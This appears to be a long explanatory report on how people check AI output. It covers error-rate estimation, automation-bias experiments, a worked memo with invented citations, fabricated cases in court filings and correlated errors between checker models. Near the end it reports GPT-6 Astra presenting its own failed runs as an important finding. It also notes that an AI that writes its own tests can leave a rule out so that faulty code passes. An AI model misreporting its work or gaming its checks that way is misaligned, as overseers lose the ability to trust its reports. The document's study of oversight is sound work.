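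Error rates also differ widely between tools, which the average doesn't show. In the test that NPR covered, Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the testers partly used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with its answers on the web and found similar results.

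A voter can put such a figure into the cost rule. Looking up a deadline on an official website catches nearly every wrong one, so d is close to 1. At p = 5.9%, the check is worth doing if a lost vote would matter to the voter over about 17 times as much as the trouble of looking. A two-minute check is therefore worth doing if the voter would spend more than about 34 minutes to avoid losing the vote.

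Two tools with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To bring each to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. One possible reason is that the second system's errors were easier to locate in advance.

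### Estimating the error rate from a sample

None of these figures describes the housing office's own letters, but the office can estimate their error rate by thoroughly checking a random sample. If it finds no errors in n letters, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains this rule to surgeons, drawing on a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

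If the true error rate is r, the chance that a randomly chosen letter is correct is 1 − r, and the chance that all n are correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 300 clean checks the limit is 1%, so the office can say that the error rate is under 1%, but not that it is zero. A single error among the 300 letters raises the limit to about 1.6%. The break-even rate in the first example was one letter in 150, so the office would need about 450 clean checks before it could safely stop reading every letter.

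This calculation assumes that the checker finds every error in the sample. A checker who catches only 60% of errors can conclude from 300 clean letters that the error rate is below 3/(0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%. The prevalence effect also applies to the person checking the sample, since most of the letters will be correct. The sample therefore needs a slower check than the daily one, such as comparing every date and amount with the regulation and the case file.

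O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out that the 3/n rule also requires independent events with a constant probability. Errors that cluster are not independent. If one of the tool's templates has a wrong date, every letter from that template is wrong. Checking 300 letters from 10 templates may then provide little more evidence than 10 independent checks, and 10 checks that find no errors still allow an error rate of about 26%.

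Drawing letters at random from the whole year's output largely solves this problem for the average rate. But a low average can hide a group of cases that the tool nearly always gets wrong. If letters about one unusual kind of tenancy make up 0.5% of the total, a sample of 300 will contain only one or two. The office would have to sample that group separately.

An update can change a tool's error rate. In 2025 the nonprofit States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers to voters and 8.2% of ChatGPT's, but follow-up tests in three states in 2026 found none, CyberScoop reported. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that Google's tool changed during the study, replacing written summaries with lists of links from about 2 February 2026. Lists of links contain fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain part of the improvement. In October, before the midterms, OpenAI's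 *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on voting information compiled with election officials. Other updates could make a tool worse, so the office has to restart its count of clean checks after any update.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

By the cost rule, some over-reliance is sensible. With an error rate of 0.5%, a clerk who skips the £2 check will occasionally accept a wrong letter, but skipping is still the better policy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people make this kind of trade-off when they use AI, so over-reliance is a strategic choice and not inevitable.

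In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Highlighting the AI's proposed route did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, because solving them took little effort anyway. It did on hard mazes, where checking the highlighted route took much less work than solving the maze. When the display also changed the route's colour after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

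Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as typically unintentional, which seems to conflict with this, but the two views are partly compatible because Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh effort against benefits subconsciously. People can also respond to the effort involved while misjudging how often the tool is wrong. In the experiment with boxes around letters, some participants overestimated a tool that was right only half the time. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 67% of the time, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. The groups were small and the comparison was exploratory, but the result suggests that telling users a tool's real error rate could help them decide when to check.

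The argument for saving effort weakens when someone else bears the loss. In the maze experiments, people who accepted a wrong answer lost their own bonus, but when the clerk approves a wrong deadline, the tenant loses the appeal. Suppose the clerk's only loss is an awkward conversation, which they would pay £20 to avoid. The check in the first example is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × £20 = 24p to the clerk, far less than the £2 of effort. It is therefore rational for the clerk to skip the check, even though it prevents £6 of loss overall and tenants are worse off without it.

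The office may have the same incentive if tenants who miss a deadline rarely complain. It therefore has to include the tenant's loss in L, even if it would never bear that loss itself. It can then give clerks the six minutes they need to check each letter, and count a caught error as work done.

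## Forming a judgement when the machine has already answered

An overseer usually sees the tool's answer before forming one of their own. The housing clerk opens a letter that already gives the tenant 30 days to appeal, and has to judge the deadline with that number on the screen. The clerk may accept a wrong deadline, or may distrust the tool and change a correct one. Researchers have measured both mistakes and tried to reduce them by presenting AI advice in many different ways. A good countermeasure raises the clerk's sensitivity, d′, instead of only making the clerk more suspicious.

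### How far wrong advice shifts people's answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide a patient's next steps. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

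| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists rejected correct suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Counting those rejections as false alarms and those corrections as catches gives them a d′ of about 0. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for the moderately experienced group and 0.8 for the very experienced. These values are rough, and probably too low because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category counts as having missed the error.

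The radiologists never read the same mammograms unaided, so the experiment can't show how many they would have misjudged anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI tool that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) and once without it. On the scans where the tool raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the tool and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

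*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that such evidence comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. The prevalence effect suggests that readers would catch an even smaller share of the errors made by a tool that is rarely wrong.

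*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

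In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right, 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, 14 points less. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, participants who had it were more confident overall (77% against 65%).

Participants who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were already tempting and some participants would have reached them alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It implies that wrong advice made people miss about three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved, even though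 they consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles.

People were more likely to follow AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test. Knowing about AI might also help people resist wrong answers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer.

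With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people who know more rely on it about the right amount.

However, they counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the low rate at the top of the scale could mean that knowledgeable people resisted wrong advice or that they ignored right advice. That rate also comes from few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 got full marks on both knowledge questions. The experiment shows that people's background in AI is related to how often they follow its advice, but not that AI literacy helps them tell good advice from bad.

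### Rejecting advice that is right

The best-known evidence for under-reliance is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, their final diagnosis and their next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

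The trial didn't measure whether the doctors saw the right answers and dismissed them. GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds. The doctors wrote their own prompts, so they may have received worse answers.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers supports that explanation. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors pasted in each case, and the system returned its own diagnoses and next steps. Doctors who saw its analysis first averaged 85%, and those who answered before seeing it averaged 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. So when doctors reliably received a full answer, they made good use of it. They also had more experience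 with generative AI than the doctors in the earlier trial, which may explain part of the improvement.

AI also improved doctors' decisions about what to do for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only the usual resources. The 2024 null result is therefore weak evidence that doctors in general discount good advice.

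*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In another study, professional forecasters lost accuracy because they gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. The paper also cites fieldwork in three radiology departments. In two of them, radiologists found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's results with their own that they stopped considering the AI's results.

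Experts who reject more advice of every kind have a different threshold from novices, but not necessarily a higher d′. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did seem more skilled without being overly suspicious. They accepted right suggestions as often as the novices did and corrected more of the wrong ones, though the experiment included only five such radiologists.

### A worked case: advice on used-car prices

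Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured both mistakes in one experiment. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings, with photographs, technical details and advice from the AI model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI's advice was right on 75% of them.

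Participants rejected 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity was therefore

d′ = z(0.39) − z(0.28) ≈ −0.28 − (−0.59) ≈ 0.3.

A d′ of about 0.3 is very low. In a task with two possible answers, someone who ignored the advice and was right 56% of the time would contradict 56% of the wrong advice and 44% of the right advice, giving a d′ of 2 × z(0.56), or about 0.3.

Rejecting right advice did more harm than the error rates alone suggest, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they introduced more than two errors for every one they corrected. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the average participant in any group.

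Some groups saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation in words, the separate verdicts the AI had reached from the photographs and from the technical details, or both.

| What people saw | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 32% | 44% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 28% | 36% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
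| Overall verdict with explanation | 28% | 40% | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 23% | 35% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

People with the fullest display made more correct decisions than people with the simplest one, but mainly because they rejected less advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their d′ scores, which measure how well they told right advice from wrong, were 0.31 and 0.38, a difference well within the margin of error. An organisation that measured only accuracy would conclude that the fuller display had made its staff better at judging the AI, when they were mostly agreeing with it more.

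Showing people the separate verdicts cut the catch rate from 37.5% to 25% on listings where the verdicts agreed, but changed almost nothing where they disagreed. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

In a working system, disagreement might be a real sign of error. Mishra and colleagues deliberately removed that link and gave participants no feedback, so their experiment can't show whether people would learn to use a warning that worked.

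With a d′ of 0.3, the best policy depends heavily on what each mistake costs. If both cost the same, rejecting advice pays only when it looks more than three times as typical of wrong advice as of right advice, because right advice is three times as common. In the bell-curve model, that ratio is

e^(0.3x − 0.045),

where x is how suspicious the advice looks, in standard deviations above the average for right advice. The ratio reaches 3 only when x is about 3.8, which almost never happens. The best policy is therefore to accept practically everything.

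Now suppose that accepting wrong advice causes a loss of three units and rejecting right advice causes a loss of one. With the best threshold, people reject 56% of the wrong advice and 44% of the right advice. Over 100 listings, the total loss is 66 units, compared with 75 for accepting everything. Even the best threshold reduces the loss only a little when people can barely tell right advice from wrong.

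### Answering first and taking longer

A countermeasure can raise d′, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, only if it gives them a cue that differs between the two or helps them use the cues they already have. A banner warning that AI makes mistakes appears on every letter, so it can't show the clerk which letter is wrong. It may still help if it prompts the clerk to look up the deadline.

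People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer have their own to compare with it. Suppose a clerk gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right alone, and does equally well on the ones the AI gets wrong. The clerk's answer will then differ from the AI's on 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Rejecting the AI's answer whenever the two differ would give a d′ of 1.68. A clerk who can only guess gets no such benefit, because the two answers will differ half the time whether the AI is right or wrong.

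It is unclear whether people gain this benefit in practice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the three-point difference between doctors who answered first and those who saw the AI's analysis first could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did better by 8.9 percentage points. The researchers didn't record how often doctors caught wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether answering first raises d′.

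Answering first also affected the AI. Doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. The system was told to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of cases its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answers. A tool that repeats the user's view provides little check on it. A clerk who wants a second opinion should therefore write down the deadline before opening the draft and keep that date out of the prompt.

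Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people wait or think before they can accept the advice. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which it reduced over-reliance but required more effort. Less over-reliance doesn't necessarily mean a higher d′, since people may just have become more suspicious of the advice. In the car-price experiment, d′ was only 0.3 even though everyone had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. There was no comparison group that could answer sooner, so the experiment can't show whether the wait helped.

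In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested the opposite of a delay by giving some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, people solved 46.9% of the puzzles with unlimited time and 32.6% with the limit. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the follow rates imply a d′ of about 0.2 with unlimited time and slightly below zero with the limit. That difference could be due to chance, and it may be exaggerated because the study counted people who ran out of time as wrong. But the time limit clearly made people worse at solving the puzzles, and so less able to find their own answer to compare with the chatbot's.

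### Explanations, uncertainty and abstention

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no AI advice. Others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, and by 7.2 points compared with the diagnosis alone.

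Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they didn't. They did follow right diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning (91% to 94%) than without it (81% to 90%).

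GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right on 80% of the cases, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers compared only the cases where the AI was right in every group or wrong in every group, the reasoning made no significant difference. This left fewer cases, so a modest benefit could still exist.

Radiologists did worst with wrong AI advice when it came as a list of possible diagnoses. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, they still adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the five options may have looked complete and discouraged people from thinking of others. However, the AI was wrong on different cases in different groups, so these rates may partly reflect how hard the cases were.

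In the car-price experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75%, but the catch rate hardly changed, at 40% without explanations and 38% with them. The explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people could follow the highlighted route and see it cross a wall. An explanation is more likely to raise d′ when the reader can check it this way.

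Stated uncertainty could help even a reader who can't check the answer. Suppose the housing tool marked 60% of its wrong letters as doubtful and 10% of its right ones. A clerk who rejected exactly the marked letters would have a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, without knowing any housing law. If the tool marked 30% of both the wrong and the right letters, the same clerk's d′ would be 0.

Mishra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong when they saw how likely it was to be correct. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study in which people over-relied less on the AI when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, although such a drop could also result from accepting less advice overall, whether right or wrong. The benefit depends on how well the tool's confidence tracks its errors, and in the study by Xu and colleagues it tracked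 them poorly.

In the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch recommends showing radiologists confidence levels. The release also suggests teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram experiment did not test any of these measures.

A tool can also abstain from giving advice on some cases. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react to this in a series of personal finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on every decision, while for others the AI withheld it on randomly chosen ones. Abstention made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more likely to accept the advice they did receive, but it tended to make other people less likely to accept it. The researchers think constant advice tires confident users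 because they have to keep comparing it with their own view, and that occasional abstention gives them a break.

All the advice in that experiment was correct, so accepting more of it meant less under-reliance. The same users might also have accepted more wrong advice, but the experiment included none, so it couldn't test this. A system in real use would withhold advice when its confidence was low, so the advice it did give would contain fewer errors. The clerk would then get the hardest letters without a draft, and errors in the other drafts would be so rare that the clerk could catch a smaller share of them because of the prevalence effect.

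### Pay and feedback

The largest gain in d′ came from incentives and feedback, with no change to the AI's answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, rejections of its wrong answers rose from 20% to 42%, while rejections of its right answers fell from 12% to 8%. Their d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. More suspicion alone couldn't have produced this result, because it would have increased both kinds of rejection.

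Most of the improvement may have come from people thinking harder and solving the puzzles better. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 64.2% of people with pay and feedback were right, compared with 42.4% of the others. When the chatbot was available but wrong, 45.5% and 30.7% were right. In both groups, wrong advice therefore reduced correct answers by a little under 30%, about the same share as in the first experiment.

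The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which helped. Pay could encourage the housing clerk to look up a deadline, but it would probably help less with a judgement the clerk can't check. Immediate feedback is harder to provide because the office often doesn't know which letters were wrong. The office could provide it for the sample of letters it has already checked thoroughly.

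## Checking a finished answer, document or program

Comparing each claim in an AI draft with something outside the draft is more reliable than reading it through and stopping at anything that looks odd, as people often do. Reading through finds clumsy sentences and misspelt names, but an invented source usually looks as normal as the text around it. Editors, accountants and programmers all use versions of the claim-by-claim method.

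| Step | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims that matter | Doubtful claims that a quick reading passes over | Anything the draft leaves out |
| Rank them by the harm if wrong | None directly, but it puts the time where errors cost most | Errors in claims ranked too low to check |
| Trace each claim to a source outside the tool | Invented sources, misquotations, misdescribed sources | Mistakes in the source itself |
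| Recompute the numbers | Slips in arithmetic, totals that don't add up | Wrong figures put into a correct sum |
| Run code against tests written independently | Wrong results on the cases tested | Cases nobody thought to test |
| Look for what is missing | Exceptions, later changes, contrary evidence | Omissions the checker doesn't know to look for |

A source is outside the tool if it would be the same even if the tool had never run, like a published regulation or a tenant's file. A summary of the regulation by the same chatbot doesn't qualify. How far down the ranked list to go depends on how much time and money the checking takes and how much loss it prevents.

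### A memo with four errors

Suppose that, in a made-up city, a tenant moves out of a flat four months before the lease ends. The housing office asks its AI tool whether the tenant owes anything, and the tool drafts this memo:

> Under rule 12 of the city's tenancy rules, a tenant who leaves early "must pay rent until a new tenant moves in". The housing tribunal confirmed this in *Aldous v. Northgate* (2019). The flat stood empty for nine weeks at £150 a week, so the tenant owes £1,450. The office should send a bill for this amount.

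The clerk lists five claims: the wording of rule 12, the tribunal's decision, the nine weeks, the weekly rent and the total. They rank the wording of the rule first, because if the tenant doesn't have to pay, any bill is wrong. They rank the total last, because an error there would cost the tenant less and the office could easily refund it.

The clerk then opens the tenancy rules on the city's website. Rule 12 is real, but it says a tenant who leaves early "may be required to pay" rent. The office therefore has a choice, which the memo presents as an obligation. A clerk who checked only that rule 12 exists would have missed the difference.

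A search of the tribunal's published decisions finds no *Aldous v. Northgate*. That doesn't prove the tool invented the case, because some tribunals don't publish every decision. The clerk therefore asks the tribunal's office, which has no record of it either. The clerk has to delete the whole sentence, because removing only the case name would leave an unsupported claim about what the tribunal confirmed.

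The tenancy record shows that the flat was empty for nine weeks and that the rent was £150 a week. 9 × £150 is £1,350, so the memo's total is £100 too high. Recomputing the total finds this error in seconds, but if the flat had really been empty for seven weeks, the bill could have been wrong even with correct multiplication.

Every sentence about the rules and the money is now accurate, but the recommendation may still be wrong. Rule 15 exempts tenants who leave because their home is unfit to live in, and this tenant's file contains three unanswered complaints about broken heating. The clerk finds the exception only by reading the rules around rule 12 and asking what would change the answer. This is the hardest step because the memo does not mention rule 15. It can also be the most valuable, because the arithmetic might not have mattered if the clerk had found the exception first.

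The office might next ask the tool for a program that calculates such bills from the office's records. Before seeing the program, the clerk should use the rules to work out what a few tenants owe: £1,350 for nine empty weeks at £150, nothing if a new tenant moves in at once, and nothing if the heating failed. If the tool also writes the tests, it may leave rule 15 out of both the program and the tests, and the program will pass despite the error. The clerk's tests can miss the rule too, because a clerk who has never read rule 15 won't write a test for it.

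### What people do now

The best recent evidence on everyday checking is *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. They surveyed 1,503 people online in May 2025, using a sample matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. In one open question, they asked whether people check AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

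About 25% described comparing the output with other sources, mostly search engines and websites. A few compared the answers of several AI tools. These shares are probably too low, because people answering an open question mention only what comes to mind. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when the only errors are hard to spot. A clerk who waited to become suspicious would have missed all four errors in the housing memo, except perhaps the one in the sum.

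The survey measured what people say they do, not whether they really check or find anything when they do. People who don't check gave sensible reasons as well as poor ones. Some use AI only for entertainment, some trust it because it has been right before, and some said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time. Many respondents wanted instructions on how to check. They also reacted much better to the phrase "Verify the results" than to the reminder that AI can make mistakes, which most of them already knew.

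Kelley and colleagues also cite *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey of knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues. The workers reported checking AI output against its cited sources or independent ones, but said that lack of time and other barriers limited their critical thinking. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. These are self-reports too, and the link could run either way, since someone who rarely checks the tool's output has few chances to lose confidence in it.

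People look at sources when it is easy to do so. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each saw eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents without leaving the page, and then either used the verdict or chose to do more research. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10–28% of people clicked.

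Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. If choosing more research counts as rejecting the verdict, their catch rate was 64% and their false-alarm rate was 27%, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. People judging used-car prices with AI advice had a d′ of about 0.3, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

Some participants also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Only 55–57% of them opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation, but d′ was roughly 1.0 in every group. The explanations summarised the evidence, so they may have replaced some of the reading without much loss.

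Warren and colleagues attribute people's success to the evidence, but every group could open it, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The researchers also chose the documents and told participants that these were reasonably reliable. In ordinary use people have to judge reliability for themselves, and some participants judged it poorly, taking the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

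### Invented citations in court

Some people skip the tracing step when they prepare court filings. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI tool made up, usually a citation to a case. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

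People representing themselves, who may not know where to look up a case, filed 885 of the US cases. Lawyers were involved in 587, even though they do know where to look. By Vaquill's count, US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, by the barrister Matthew Lee, counts 38 decisions in Britain, 21 involving people without a lawyer and 10 involving lawyers.

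Nobody knows how many filings contain such errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the database undercounts them: courts don't spot every invented citation, they don't mention every one they spot, and most state trial decisions never appear where Charlotin could find them. Nobody knows how many filings are written with AI either, so the growth in recorded cases could come from more use of AI, less careful use or more alert judges.

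A document can look convincing and still contain false information. Cronkite News (2025) reported a typical case in which a lawyer's brief about a Social Security claim in Arizona cited decisions with case numbers and the initials of real judges. Three of those decisions did not exist, and the judge found that 12 of the 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Searching the court's records for any one of the three case numbers would have revealed the problem in about two minutes.

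A search for the case does not catch every error, though. The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from US filings, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Of these, 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, which a search exposes. Another 20% were false quotations, most of which can be found by searching the decision for the quoted words. The remaining 26% misdescribed real decisions. To find these, someone with some legal knowledge has to read the relevant part of the decision, which takes longer than two minutes.

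Omissions rarely appear in this database. A judge can show that a case doesn't exist, but a brief that leaves out an unfavourable decision looks much like ordinary one-sided argument. The database therefore mostly records the errors that are easiest to prove, which aren't necessarily the most common or harmful.

Users of specialist AI tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17–33% in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. AI errors can appear in judges' orders as well as in court filings. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft the judge's order, which contained a non-existent decision and made-up passages of legislation.

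Correcting errors badly can make matters worse. In a federal court in Oregon, lawyers deleted the fake cases they had cited but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly established. The court called this a cover-up rather than a correction, according to Vaquill. The housing clerk avoids the same mistake by deleting the whole tribunal sentence.

### Faults in work that looks finished

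Newer models make fewer errors that a search can expose. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, reports that its weak points were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. Court cases involving such errors are still increasing, but many of the filings were probably written with older or free tools.

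The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work and graded them by the standard it sets for employees. Its November 2026 review, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In an earlier round in October, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A reader could check every citation and number in a research plan and still miss that weakness.

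*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models in the October round. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about what those models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, so to find the mistake, someone had to open the failed runs and ask why they were blank.

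Anthropic found related faults in Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In a test with teams of biologists, it cited literature only shallowly connected to the problem and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, according to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The checker therefore has to confirm that a cited source exists, says what the draft claims, and is relevant to the question. Judging relevance usually takes someone who knows the field.

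### Asking another model to check

A document can still contain errors after an AI tool has checked it. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a 2026 case in Louisiana in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000.

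Checking an answer with a different company's model may not catch its errors, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have given the same answers itself.

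Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known right answer. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges:

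n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

By this measure, three models from three companies supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

The same figures show how many errors a second model would let through. If two models are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60.

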